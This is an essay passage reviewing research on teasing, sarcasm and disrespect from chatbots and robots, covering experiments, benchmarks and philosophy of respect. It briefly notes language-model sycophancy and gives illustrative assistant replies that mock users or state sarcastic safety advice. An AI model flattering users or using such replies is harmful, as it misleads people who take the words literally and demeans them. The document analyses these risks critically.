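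A developer who writes a teasing personality for an assistant is much like a teaser. The developer knows the character is meant to be fond of the user and reads its lines that way, but the user sees only the lines. A colleague who has never seen the instructions would probably be a better judge of them. Kruger and colleagues also found that the harsher a tease seemed to outside coders, the worse targets rated it and the better teasers rated it. They want this odd result replicated before anyone relies on it, but it should concern anyone who is pleased with a cutting line they have just written.

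### Can a machine tease at all?

One could argue that a provocation from a conversational AI can't be taken as friendly. A friendly tease shows that the teaser likes the target enough to take a liberty. A machine likes nobody and has no shared history with the user, so it has no friendliness to show, and its tease is only a provocation.

The argument assumes that a tease needs a kind intention behind it, and research on children gives this some support. Colle, Grosse and colleagues (2023) write in *Just teasing* that a child can take a tease as a positive event only by understanding that the annoying behavior is meant to be playful and sociable. But that concerns what the target believes. The writers in Kruger's last study had known their targets for ten minutes and were following instructions, yet on average targets took the playful descriptions better than the hostile ones (2.45 against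 1.81 out of 5). That difference didn't require real affection, though 2.45 is still a low score. The targets also thought a fellow student had chosen to write those things, whereas users know they are talking to a machine.

No experiment on teasing can settle whether a language model has anything resembling affection. The user's reaction depends more on whether the user believes it does. Someone who is sure that an assistant feels nothing won't take its teasing as a sign of fondness, but could still enjoy it as a game, much as audiences enjoy a rude ventriloquist's dummy.

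Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill (2020) review evidence that infants tease their parents before they can talk, by doing something unexpected, apparently on purpose. This suggests that teasing doesn't require sophisticated thought. It doesn't show that teasing is possible without affection, though, since babies are attached to their parents and care how they react.

The claim about shared history is true of an assistant that starts every conversation afresh, but much less true of one with a memory feature. The plaque joke works only if the system has a record of earlier Sundays, which the user also remembers, so in a limited sense the two have a history. But friends also remember which jokes hurt. A system that stores the weekly egg question, but not the user's embarrassment when it came up, could tease the user about it without knowing that the joke might hurt. It may also bring up something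 the user mentioned for an entirely different reason. No published experiment seems to compare the same tease with and without memory, so it is unclear whether a stored history makes teasing feel friendlier or more intrusive.

Companion apps are another hard case, because some people talk to the same character for months. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examines how online communities respond when members share harmful or transgressive output from companion chatbots. Many responded with irony, memes or enthusiasm, and humor and entertainment accounted for over a quarter of the topics in their comments. The researchers conclude that users are more entertained than alarmed, and that the jokes help normalize toxic relationships. But people tend to post what they expect others to enjoy, and laughing with a crowd at a chatbot's lapse is different from feeling teased by it in private. The analysis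 is evidence that regular users can find a provocation funny, but it offers little evidence about whether they take it as friendly.

So the argument is too strong. People can take a machine's remarks as teasing, whatever is or isn't behind them. But when a joke goes wrong, most assistants have much less to fall back on than a friend who has been kind for years.

### A robot that ran people down

In a 2019 experiment, Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested provocation with almost no playful signals. *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* reports that 40 people played a strategy game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat across the table. Pepper made encouraging comments to half of them and discouraging ones, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player", to the other half. The comments were scripted and did not depend on how well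 anyone was playing.

In each of 35 rounds, the player chose one of eight gates. The screen showed each gate's reward (R), its penalty (Y) and the probability that a guard was behind it (g). The average payoff from choosing a gate is

U = R(1 − g) − gY

A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard is therefore worth 6 − 1 = 5 points. A perfectly rational player would always choose the gate with the highest U. Real players only lean towards it, and Roth and colleagues measured how strongly with a standard model:

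probability of choosing a gate = exp(λU) / sum of exp(λU) over all eight gates

If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to perfect rationality. The encouraged group had a λ of 0.58 and the discouraged group 0.51. If one gate was worth a point more than another, encouraged players were about 1.8 times as likely to choose it as the other, and discouraged players about 1.7 times.

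Roth and colleagues conclude that discouragement made people play less rationally, but the evidence is weak. They report no significance test for the difference in λ, which is small compared with the gap between either group and the people who had played the game online in an earlier study (0.77). Among participants who went on to play a second session with the robot's manner reversed, the discouraged players had the higher λ in the first session (0.39, compared with 0.23 for the encouraged players). The two groups also won about equally often, with 16 of the 20 discouraged players and 15 of the 20 encouraged ones beating the robot. No group played against a silent or neutral Pepper, so even a real difference could have come from the encouragement.

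The effect on people's feelings is better established. Players whom Pepper discouraged liked the activity less and were in a worse mood afterward. They also found the robot less cheerful and optimistic, but no less human-like or cute. One said, "It kept making me doubt myself." Players did not see their results until all the rounds were over, so Pepper's remarks were their only feedback during the game. Some may have taken "terrible player" as information about their score.

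Another participant disliked the robot's comments but added, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". Innovations Report's *Trash talk hurts, even when it comes from a robot* says that performance dropped regardless of how much people knew about technology, though the paper doesn't break down performance by technical knowledge. The participant's remark suggests that people can dislike an insult from a machine without holding the machine responsible. By the same reasoning, a user who can't blame a robot for its script would have little reason to think its teasing shows fondness.

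Pepper's comments were barely teasing by Keltner's account, though news coverage called them trash talk. They contained almost no exaggeration and no shared joke. The experiment is therefore a useful test of what happens when a provocation lacks the signals that mark it as playful. It would have been more useful with a third group that heard the same digs delivered in an obviously playful way.

### Laughing at oneself and laughing at others

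A small Austrian experiment is sometimes cited as evidence that people prefer a robot that laughs at itself to one that laughs at others. Mirnig, Stadler and colleagues, in *Robot Humor*, had 22 people watch a scene between two robots. NAO, a small humanoid, walks past iCat, a stationary robot with an expressive face. It boasts of being expensive and advanced, calls iCat a "rusty bucket", turns its back and falls over. Everyone watched four versions, which differed only in who laughed at the fall, and rated how likable each robot was on a five-point scale:

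| Who laughed | iCat, the target of the insults | NAO, which made the insults and fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.07 | 2.00 |
| iCat, at NAO | 3.90 | 2.11 |
| NAO, at itself | 3.89 | 2.26 |
| Both | 3.64 | 2.35 |

Mirnig and colleagues' figures show that participants liked iCat, the robot that gloated, far more than NAO, the robot with the positive form of humor, in every version. Their conclusion acknowledges that people preferred iCat, but their abstract states that participants liked NAO significantly more. People probably preferred iCat because NAO had been a bully. Looks don't explain the gap, since the two robots scored almost identically (3.54 for iCat and 3.58 for NAO) when the researchers later had 22 people rate them standing still.

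The laughter made little difference. Neither robot's rating changed significantly from one version to another, although the gap between their ratings was significantly smaller when both laughed than when neither did. iCat's rating was about the same when it gloated as when it stayed quiet and NAO laughed at itself. NAO gained at most a quarter of a point from laughing at itself alone, far too little to offset the insults. The audience may have felt that NAO deserved iCat's laughter. Nobody in the audience was insulted or laughed at, so the study didn't test how people feel when a robot laughs at them.

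### Few tests with language models

Few studies have directly tested teasing by language models. The closest from 2025 or 2026 appears to be Dregger and colleagues' experiment with a film-recommending bot, whose mocking version left people less satisfied. Their definition of aggressive humor covers sarcasm, teasing and other jokes made without enough regard for how they might affect the user, so the experiment did not include a bot that teased people with clear signals of good will.

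Every other version except the self-mocking bot satisfied users significantly more than the mocking one. Joking at its own expense made the bot sound nicer but did not clearly make it more satisfying to use.

Other researchers have deliberately left teasing out. For *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), a language model wrote health stories for 31 adults aged 61 to 82. The instructions for the humorous stories allowed narrators to laugh gently at themselves but excluded teasing, sarcasm and ridicule. This was sensible with older people and medical subjects, but the study therefore doesn't show how the participants would have reacted to teasing.

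Language models disagree about which jokes are acceptable. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models rated jokes of different styles that had nothing to do with anyone's social identity. Claude gave aggressive jokes an average of 1.8 for acceptability, while the GPT, Grok and Gemini models gave them between 4.2 and 4.4. Claude gave self-deprecating jokes 2.7, while the GPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models gave them at least 4.1. A developer who used one model to screen another's teasing would get very different results depending on the screening model.

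### Topic, power and the safest target

How a tease comes across depends a good deal on its subject. Kruger and colleagues sorted the teases between friends and relatives by topic and compared the average ratings of teasers and targets:

| Topic of the tease | Teasers | Targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 8.78 | 5.59 | 3.19 |
| Relationships or sex | 8.77 | 6.00 | 2.77 |
| Behavior | 7.90 | 7.21 | 0.69 |
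| Other | 8.27 | 7.07 | 1.20 |

Some of these averages come from very few people (only five teasers described a tease about behavior), and Kruger and colleagues decided on the comparison after the fact. The pattern is still plausible. One of the teases about behavior concerned a sister who had spelled DNA "denay", and a person can learn to spell much more easily than they can change their face. An assistant that jokes about a user's weekly egg question is less likely to offend than one that jokes about how the user looks in a photo they uploaded for advice on clothes.

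Jokes about gender and ethnicity are even riskier. *"Just kidding." The consequences of "friendly" intergroup teases* describes a pilot study of such remarks, prompted by concern that targets may find them demeaning even when the teaser means them playfully. The target may hear a judgment on a whole group, and an assistant can't excuse the joke by saying it belongs to that group.

Power also matters in teasing. *Teasing in Hierarchical and Intimate Relations* (Keltner, Young and colleagues, 1998) applied Goffman's idea of face to members of a college fraternity and to romantic couples. Low-status members and partners who were satisfied with their relationship teased in friendlier ways. Junior members have good reason to be careful, since offending a senior member could have bad consequences for them.

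By that comparison an assistant should tease gently, because it takes the user's orders and the user can leave whenever they like. But users often come to an assistant because they don't know something, and at that moment it has the upper hand. A joke about their ignorance can then feel like a superior talking down. Roommates can also tease each other back, and each has some dignity to lose. A user can tease an assistant too, but few people will feel that this evens the score. (A roast that the user asked for is different, because the request shows that they want to play.)

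Jokes that an assistant makes about itself avoid most of these difficulties. They don't threaten the user's face, and the user can enjoy them without detecting any hidden affection. Missing the playfulness also does less harm, because the user hears an odd remark about a machine rather than the insult they would hear in a tease. This lower risk is a better reason to prefer such jokes than anything in the robot study.

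An assistant's jokes about itself can still do damage if they concern the ability the user is relying on. Saying "I have never successfully eaten an egg" is harmless, but an assistant that says "I'm hopeless with numbers" right after working out a dose of medicine gives the user a good reason to doubt the dose.

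## Sarcasm: when the words and the meaning differ

When an assistant calls itself hopeless with numbers, the user has to decide whether it is serious. Sarcasm always requires that decision. Suppose a user asks whether they can microwave an egg in its shell, and the assistant replies, "Brilliant idea. Nothing has ever gone wrong with that." Eggs can explode this way, so the reply is meant as a warning, but a user who takes it literally will read it as a recommendation.

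Sarcasm is verbal irony used to criticize. In verbal irony, a speaker says one thing to convey another, often the opposite, and expects the listener to notice. A liar could give the same reply about the egg but would want the user to believe it. Plain criticism, such as "That's a bad idea", is meant literally. Teasing overlaps with sarcasm, but a tease can also be literal ("You ask about eggs a lot"), and sarcasm can be about the weather or the government and need not be playful.

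An ironic remark can even be true. *Irony* (Giora, 1998) discusses a farmer in a drought-stricken area who says something true on a hot day and is still being ironic, because the remark doesn't suit the circumstances. A developer who checked an assistant's replies only for false statements would miss some of its sarcasm.

### From the words to the meaning

A user who understands the reply about the microwave has to get through roughly these steps:

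1. They read the words, which praise the plan and imply that it is safe.
2. They notice that this doesn't fit. Perhaps they have heard that eggs burst in microwaves, or "nothing has ever gone wrong" seems too sweeping to be sincere.
3. They look for an explanation. The assistant might be wrong, it might be deceiving them, or it might be openly saying something it doesn't mean.
4. If they settle on irony, they work out the message (don't microwave the egg) and the attitude (the idea was silly, and perhaps so was the person who had it).

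The third step is harder with an assistant than with a friend. A friend who cooks surely knows about eggs, so irony is the best explanation. Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound certain, so a user could reasonably conclude that the assistant has made a mistake.

The order of the steps follows the philosopher Paul Grice's account, in which a listener rejects the literal meaning before looking for another. Raymond Gibbs's direct access theory holds that a listener can go straight to the ironic meaning in the right context. Vance (2012), in *An Evaluative Review of the Pragmatics of Irony*, rejects both accounts of the mental process and prefers Rachel Giora's graded salience hypothesis, which says that people reach the most familiar meaning first. People say "Oh, great" sarcastically so often that the sarcastic sense may come to mind at once, but a new sarcastic line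 about microwaves takes more work to understand.

Other theories describe what the ironist is doing. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig treat irony as pretense, in which the speaker acts as if addressing somebody who would take the words at face value. *On Irony & Negation* (Giora, 1995) discusses the echoic account, in which the speaker repeats a thought that someone else might have, in order to show their own attitude toward it. The egg reply could be an echo of the user's hope that the microwave would work, or a pretense of being a machine that approves of every plan. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Many users have seen this, so they could easily mistake mock approval for real sycophancy.

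### Does irony soften criticism or sharpen it?

Dews and Winner (1995), in *Muting the Meaning*, had people read short stories that ended with either a literal insult or an ironic one. Readers rated the ironic insults as less critical and the speakers as less annoyed. A second experiment found that irony also weakens praise. Dews and Winner explain these results with the tinge hypothesis, in which the literal words color how the listener hears the intended meaning. The compliment in a sarcastic "brilliant idea", for example, would slightly soften the criticism.

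Shelly Dews and others played ironic and literal criticisms to 89 people, from five-year-olds to adults, and every age group found the ironic ones milder. The ability to understand irony emerged between the ages of five and six. Older participants found ironic criticism funnier than younger ones did, but not meaner.

Colston (1997), in *Salting a Wound or Sugaring a Pill*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Undergraduates in four experiments rated how much condemnation critical remarks expressed, and in many cases they rated ironic remarks as more condemning than literal ones. If a basketball player misses a free throw and loses the game, "Nice shot" may hurt more than "Terrible shot", plausibly because it reminds the player of what should have happened.

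Both findings can be right, because a remark can be gentler in one respect and crueler in another. Huang, Gino and Galinsky (2015), in *The highest form of intelligence*, describe an earlier study by Toplak and Katz in which people judged sarcastic criticism to be both more mocking and more positive than sincere criticism. If both findings are right, irony probably softens a small complaint between people who get on well, where the mockery matters little. It probably makes criticism harsher when the person minds about the failure, because the kind words describe what they wanted and didn't get. Nobody seems to have tested this distinction directly.

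According to research that Huang, Gino and Galinsky review, people who make sarcastic remarks and onlookers both find the remarks funnier and less aggressive than the targets do. Study participants who read a story about an insult are onlookers, and so are developers who read an assistant's conversations to check its tone. Both groups may therefore underestimate how much a remark hurts.

People also have reasons for irony that an assistant lacks. *Why not say it directly?* (Dews, Kaplan and Winner, 1995) lists showing self-control among irony's functions, along with humor, softening criticism and protecting the relationship. A colleague who says "Lovely" through clenched teeth gets some credit for not shouting. Few users would think an assistant had been about to shout at them, so it is unlikely to get the same credit.

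An ironic compliment, which praises in insulting words, is riskier than an ironic criticism. *The roles of politeness* (2006) explains why politeness should make ironic compliments rarer than ironic criticisms and harder to understand. If an assistant responds to a good essay with "Terrible, nobody will get past the first page", a user who misses the irony thinks the essay is bad, whereas a user who misses the irony in "Brilliant idea" thinks they have received a compliment.

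### Sarcasm without a voice

In speech, people can hear sarcasm as well as infer it. Sarcastic speakers slow down, flatten or raise their pitch and change the quality of their voice, as *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) explains. E-mail and text chat remove these vocal cues, and senders don't seem to notice how much they have lost.

One of the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) tested how well people recognize sarcasm in e-mail and in speech. In each of 30 pairs, one student sent the other a mix of serious and sarcastic statements about ordinary subjects such as campus food, and the receiver had to say which were which. Some pairs used e-mail and others used their voices. Senders in both groups expected their partners to get about 78% right. Listeners got roughly three-quarters right, but e-mail readers got 56%, when guessing would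 have given them 50%. Yet these readers believed they had judged about 90% correctly.

This happens because a sender "hears" the sarcastic tone while typing and forgets that the reader can't. In another of the experiments, people were less overconfident after reading their messages aloud in the wrong tone. A developer could do the same by reading an assistant's sarcastic lines aloud as if they were sincere. For example, "Brilliant idea. Nothing has ever gone wrong with that" sounds quite natural in a cheerful voice.

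Chatbot users might understand sarcasm more or less often than the 56% in this experiment. The students' statements came with little context, while an assistant's remark follows a question and can be exaggerated freely, which could make its sarcasm easier to recognize. But the students knew that some of the messages were sarcastic, and most users expect an assistant to be earnest and have no reason to look for irony, unless they have chosen ChatGPT's Cynical setting. The experiment still gives developers good reason to doubt their own estimates of how often users would misread an assistant.

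### Sarcasm, creativity and trust

Sarcasm might also help people think. That was the hopeful part of the paper by Huang, Gino and Galinsky, who ran four experiments. In the first, 112 Americans recruited online wrote replies in the empty speech bubbles of drawn conversations. Some had to reply sarcastically, and others had to imagine that the first speaker was being sarcastic to them. The remaining groups did the same with sincere remarks or simply wrote whatever came to mind. Everybody then tried to solve 17 puzzles by finding a word that links three others, as "table" links manners, round and tennis. They also rated the conflict in the conversations on a scale from 1 to 11:

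| Group | Conflict | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Received sarcasm | 7.35 | 10.27 |
| Expressed sarcasm | 7.24 | 10.67 |
| Received sincere remarks | 3.89 | 7.30 |
| Expressed sincere remarks | 4.99 | 7.57 |
| No instructions about tone | 5.52 | 7.45 |

People who wrote sarcastic replies and those who received sarcasm both solved about three more puzzles and saw more conflict, but they disagreed about how funny the sarcasm was. The writers rated their own humor 6.31 out of 11, while the recipients rated the other speaker's humor 2.64, not significantly higher than people rated a sincere speaker's.

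In the second experiment, people remembered a real exchange and then tried to work out how to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks. Of those who remembered receiving sarcasm, 75% solved it, compared with 32% of those who remembered receiving a sincere remark. Huang, Gino and Galinsky argue that people think more abstractly when they have to reconcile sarcastic words with their meaning, and a third experiment supported this.

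The fourth experiment added trust as a factor. Its 258 participants first described either the person they trusted most or the person they trusted least, then imagined the conversations with that person. Sarcasm from a distrusted person raised the conflict rating to 8.28, compared with 6.75 for a sincere remark. With a trusted person, the ratings were 2.83 and 2.63, which did not differ significantly. Sarcasm helped with the puzzle in both cases.

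These are large effects for such slight treatments, and most of the groups had only 20 to 30 people. Nobody in the first or last experiment actually received a sarcastic remark from anyone. The first experiment also changed the message, not just the tone, as Huang, Gino and Galinsky admit. Somebody who says "I'm sorry" sarcastically is not sorry, so participants may have seen more conflict simply because the other person was ruder.

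Readers may also question the data because Francesca Gino co-wrote the sarcasm paper. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after allegations of misconduct in other research (GBH News, *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Her two co-authors told Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for her papers, that she collected none of the data for these four studies. The project publishes such answers without vetting them. Their answer eases the concern about her role in the data, but an independent team still needs to repeat the experiments.

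The result about trust may not apply to assistants. Participants were thinking of the person they trusted most in their lives, and they trusted that person's goodwill. Trusting an assistant to convert ounces into grams is a different kind of trust, and it may not make a sarcastic remark any less hurtful. No one appears to have tested whether sarcasm from an assistant makes users more creative.

### What language models make of sarcasm

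Early chatbots often missed sarcasm. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT recognized only 28 of 50 sarcastic headlines. One headline it mistook for real news was "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky".

The best models now do far better. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models short scenes in English and Chinese and asked them to choose what the speaker meant, usually from four options. Some scenes came from a set written for testing, and others from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. Five of the models understood this percentage of the ironic remarks:

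| Model | English, written for testing | English, sitcom | Chinese, written for testing | Chinese, sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |

A company that runs a small, cheap model may therefore have an assistant that misunderstands half of its users' sarcastic remarks. In the sitcom scenes, models were also more likely than people to err by taking a remark literally. Asking a model to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of its mistakes that were literal readings, while asking it to reason step by step slightly increased that share. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better in an actual product. With only about 20 ironic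 sitcom remarks in each language, a gap of five or ten points is also weak evidence of a real difference.

Speakers convey sarcasm largely through pitch, timing and loudness (*ProSarc*, 2026), so hearing the voice should make it easier to detect. But models that accept audio seem to rely mainly on the words. In *CLASH* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues altered recordings of English and Mandarin conversations and played them to Qwen3-Omni, which can process speech. One version kept the words but flattened the voice. Another kept the rise and fall of the voice but made the words hard to make out.

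Sun and colleagues measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen sarcastic clip a higher sarcasm score than a sincere one. Guessing would score 0.5. With the original recordings, the model scored 0.78 in English and 0.73 in Mandarin. With flattened voices, it scored 0.67 and 0.69. With only the melody of the voice, it scored 0.37 and 0.55, and it labeled every clip as not sarcastic. The English figure is below 0.5 partly because the sarcastic clips were longer. After Sun and colleagues allowed for length, the model still did clearly better with the words than with only the melody in both languages. If a user gets a wrong answer and says "Wonderful" in a flat voice, the assistant may well take the word literally and reply that it is glad to have helped.

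Producing sarcasm is easier, as with the mocking film bot, but the quality varies. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types, including polite, deadpan and raging. Human judges rated 38% more of a model's lines as successful when it was told which emotion and mismatch to aim for than when it was told only to be sarcastic. Models were poor at telling the seven types apart, which matters because a user might enjoy deadpan sarcasm but hate the raging kind.

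Robots can add the signals that text lacks. *Irony Man* (Ritschel et al., 2019) describes a robot that turns a literal remark into an ironic one and marks it with its speech, gaze and facial expression. The work aimed to make a robot's irony recognizable in conversation, and it doesn't show whether people would want irony from a machine they had asked for advice.

### When a user takes it literally

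When friends misunderstand irony, it usually does little harm, because someone looks puzzled and someone else explains. An assistant can't see a puzzled face, and the user may already have closed the chat and followed a sarcastic suggestion to microwave an egg.

The users most likely to take the sarcasm literally are the ones who needed the answer. A user has to know or suspect that eggs explode to notice that "Brilliant idea" doesn't fit, and a user who knew that would have had less reason to ask. A 95% rate of understanding would be good for a joke but poor for a safety warning, because 50 of every thousand users would still have bad advice.

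Ironic text can also lose its context when it is repeated elsewhere. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, included advice to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper whose readers know not to believe it. An assistant's sarcastic reply could also be taken literally if a user forwarded it to a relative or another program summarized it.

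Some users are less likely to catch the irony, though the evidence doesn't justify sweeping claims about any group. *Do You Hear It Now?* (Peters and colleagues, 2016) found that native English speakers were better than Arabic-speaking learners at processing spoken sarcasm. But a fluent second-language speaker who has watched years of American comedy may do better than many native speakers.

The common claim that autistic people don't understand sarcasm is too simple. Kalandadze and colleagues pooled 41 studies of figurative language in 2018 and found that autistic participants did worse on average, but the difference was small and no longer significant when researchers compared them with people of similar language ability. Autistic participants also had less trouble with irony and sarcasm than with metaphor. Being autistic therefore doesn't mean a user will miss a joke, and many other users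 will miss some.

The signals of sarcasm also differ between languages. In Mandarin, a creaky voice and a lower pitch help to mark it, so a voice assistant that used an English sarcastic tone in every language might confuse people. Models also have trouble recognizing sarcasm from some users. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that systems trained on English from countries where most people speak it as a first language do worse on varieties from countries such as India, especially with sarcasm. An assistant that uses sarcasm with a user in Delhi could therefore miss the sarcasm in the user's reply.

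Developers can avoid most of the misinformation by having the assistant always state facts literally. "No, it can explode. Unless you've been meaning to repaint the kitchen" gives the warning in plain words, so a user who misses the joke still gets the warning. Putting the warning first also matters, because someone who stops reading after "Brilliant idea" will miss a warning in the next sentence.

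## Disrespect: rudeness, condescension and contempt

When a user proposes microwaving an egg, an assistant might reply, "Brilliant idea. Nothing has ever gone wrong with that." A user who recognizes the sarcasm won't microwave the egg, but they may still feel that the assistant took them for an idiot. An assistant can also cause that feeling without irony, by being curt or by explaining what the user already knows. Whether this amounts to disrespect depends on what people owe each other.

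### Two kinds of respect

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about someone when deciding how to act, such as that she is a judge or simply that she is a person. Many philosophers think we owe everyone respect as a person, whatever they have done. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone on their merits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Darwall chiefly had moral character in mind, but people also esteem each other for skill. Nobody is entitled to esteem, so a bad cook has no claim to admiration for their cooking, though they are still owed a civil answer.

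An assistant can criticize someone's work without disrespecting them. If it says "The argument falls apart on page two," it expresses a low opinion of the essay but treats the writer as someone who can hear bad news and fix the problem. Undeserved praise would be more pleasant, but it could imply that the writer is too fragile for the truth.

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) argue in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* that recognition respect requires an assistant to support the user's need to feel in control, capable and worth taking seriously. They base these duties on psychological research which found that people lose motivation and well-being when others undermine such needs.

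Some people want deference from a machine rather than equal respect. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, argues that the older meaning of respect is hierarchical, and that the egalitarian meaning came mainly from Kant and the Enlightenment. A user who says "You're a tool, do what I asked" is asking for the older kind, while one who says "Don't talk to me like that, I'm a person" is asking for the egalitarian kind.

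For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about invented ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost. The assistant starts with tough love, then suggests that the user may be a flop whom other people find exhausting. Sixteen of the 28 called this bad behavior. Many said it hurt someone who was already down. Others objected that the assistant hadn't done what the user asked, or that a machine without feelings shouldn't comment on someone's bad day.

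More of the participants, 25 of the 28, condemned an assistant that advised a user to write a paper without logic. The two conversations differed in many ways, so this doesn't prove that people mind useless advice more than cruelty. The participants were also judging a screenshot of someone else's conversation, and being called exhausting is probably worse when it happens to you.

### Four answers about a green egg

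Suppose a user asks why their boiled eggs have a green ring around the yolk. The usual reason is overcooking, and an assistant could explain this in several ways:

| Manner | Reply | How it treats the user |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "You boiled them too long. Take them out after ten minutes." | As someone who wants the answer |
| Rude | "Too long, obviously. Can't you read a clock?" | Without ordinary courtesy |
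| Condescending | "Great question! Eggs are tricky. A timer is a little clock that beeps when it's time to stop." | As less able than they are |
| Contemptuous | "Someone who can't boil an egg isn't worth explaining things to." | As a person of no account |

The blunt reply doesn't soften the correction, but it is only about the eggs, and a user in a hurry may well prefer it. The rude reply adds a jibe to the same correction, and a user could reasonably object to the jibe while accepting the advice.

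The condescending reply contains no unkind word, which makes condescension hard to prove. In *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) explain that condescending language is not openly negative and may even include insincere praise. It arises when the speaker assumes a higher status than the listener and the listener disagrees. The explanation of a timer would be fine for a six-year-old but insulting to a pastry chef. Wang and Potts add that people often condescend without realizing it, and that the lack of intent only partly reduces the damage.

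Wang and Potts collected Reddit remarks that another user had quoted and called condescending. Paid raters checked whether each reply made that accusation. Wang and Potts then trained a language model to detect condescension in a more realistic mix, with 20 ordinary remarks for every condescending one. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.65 with the remark alone and 0.68 with the preceding part of the comment as well. Context helped less than one might expect from the theory. However, the model had no information about who the two people were, and according to the theory, their relative standing matters.

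When Wang and Potts applied their detector to whole communities, it flagged the most condescension in one devoted to jokes. They suspect that it misclassified irony and sarcasm as condescension. A developer who used such a tool to screen an assistant's replies could remove jokes while missing some patronizing explanations.

Alberts and colleagues list several forms that condescension could take in an assistant, including unneeded help and flattery or pity that sounds patronizing. They also give an example of a passive-aggressive fitness app message: "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" People who have often been treated this way may notice it sooner. Disabled adults, for instance, complain of people who use a baby voice with them or praise them extravagantly for ordinary achievements.

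Contempt goes further than rudeness or condescension. In the philosopher Macalester Bell's account, from her 2013 book *Hard Feelings*, contempt is directed at a whole person, not just something they did. The contemptuous person sees the other as low in status, feels superior by comparison, and withdraws from them, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Archer's review of *Hard Feelings* gives examples of withdrawal, such as no longer listening to someone or returning their calls.

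The contemptuous reply about the egg fits this account well because it criticizes the cook instead of the eggs and refuses further help. "You've ignored my advice three times" would be closer to resentment, which is about an act and usually leads people to confront each other.

Bell also describes a passive contempt, in which a person hardly notices the target. Machines can easily give that impression. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a participant complained that an AI-driven interview simply moves to the next question when the time runs out. The software is only following a timer, but a person who did this in the middle of someone's story would seem to consider the speaker not worth noticing.

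Bell thinks contempt can be justified, particularly toward arrogant or racist people. She argues that it removes esteem but not recognition respect, since one can despise a person and still honor their rights. Her reviewer is less sure, and calls contempt unmixed with anger dehumanizing because the person who feels it sees nothing of value in its target. Even Bell's account wouldn't justify contempt over a green yolk in the egg reply, because she requires the fault to be serious.

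### Can a machine disrespect anyone?

One of Pepper's opponents wouldn't blame the robot for remarks that someone had programmed it to make. A philosopher could turn this into an argument:

1. A machine has no attitudes.
2. Contempt is an attitude, so a machine cannot show contempt.
3. People are disrespected only if the one who insults them has a disrespectful attitude toward them.
4. So an assistant's insults disrespect nobody.

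Nobody has settled whether language models have anything like attitudes, but there is some reason to doubt that an assistant holds users in contempt in Bell's sense. After an insult, it will usually answer the next question as if nothing had happened, whereas a contemptuous person would keep avoiding the user. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistant has no attitudes.

The argument depends only on the claim that a machine cannot have contempt. A machine could still show it, because showing an attitude doesn't require having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but is polite to a friend's parents so that he can get the car. Similarly, an actor can show contempt he doesn't have, and an assistant can produce the same words.

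The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disrespect requires an attitude in whoever delivers the insult. We call slavery profoundly disrespectful of human beings, even though an institution has no feelings. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) makes a similar point with Langdon Winner's well-known account of the New York planner Robert Moses, whose bridges were too low for buses and so kept people without cars out of certain places. The bridges had no attitude toward anyone, but on Winner's account the people who decided their height wanted that result.

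The same reasoning applies to an assistant if somebody chose its manner. Suppose a company instructs its customer-service bot to treat everyone who asks for a refund as a probable liar. Although the bot has no opinion of the customers, the company evidently does, and they have good reason to feel disrespected by the company. Babushkina, whose work Alberts and colleagues discuss, holds that a robot can be disrespectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people behind it.

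Choosing to use a machine can also be a slight. The interview participant who complained about the timer called it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human at all. That is one person's view, and many people would rather describe an embarrassing symptom to a machine than to a stranger. Still, someone might object even to a courteous bot because they feel the organization didn't think them worth an employee's time.

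Alberts and colleagues answer that this approach works less well for language models, because designers can't fully control what the models produce. If an assistant insults a user and nobody planned it, the user can't infer from the insult what the makers think of them. But makers can still fail to show recognition respect, which means giving people's interests proper weight, by taking too little care. A company that knew its assistant sometimes abused users and did little about it would be giving those users' interests too little weight, even if its employees were fond of them.

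Alberts and colleagues put more emphasis on the user's experience. In their view, how a user feels treated matters morally, even if the system cannot intend offense. The earlier *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, 2023) collected examples of interfaces that people found pushy, "mothering" or passive-aggressive. Participants knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend them, but they still said the machine had treated them rudely.

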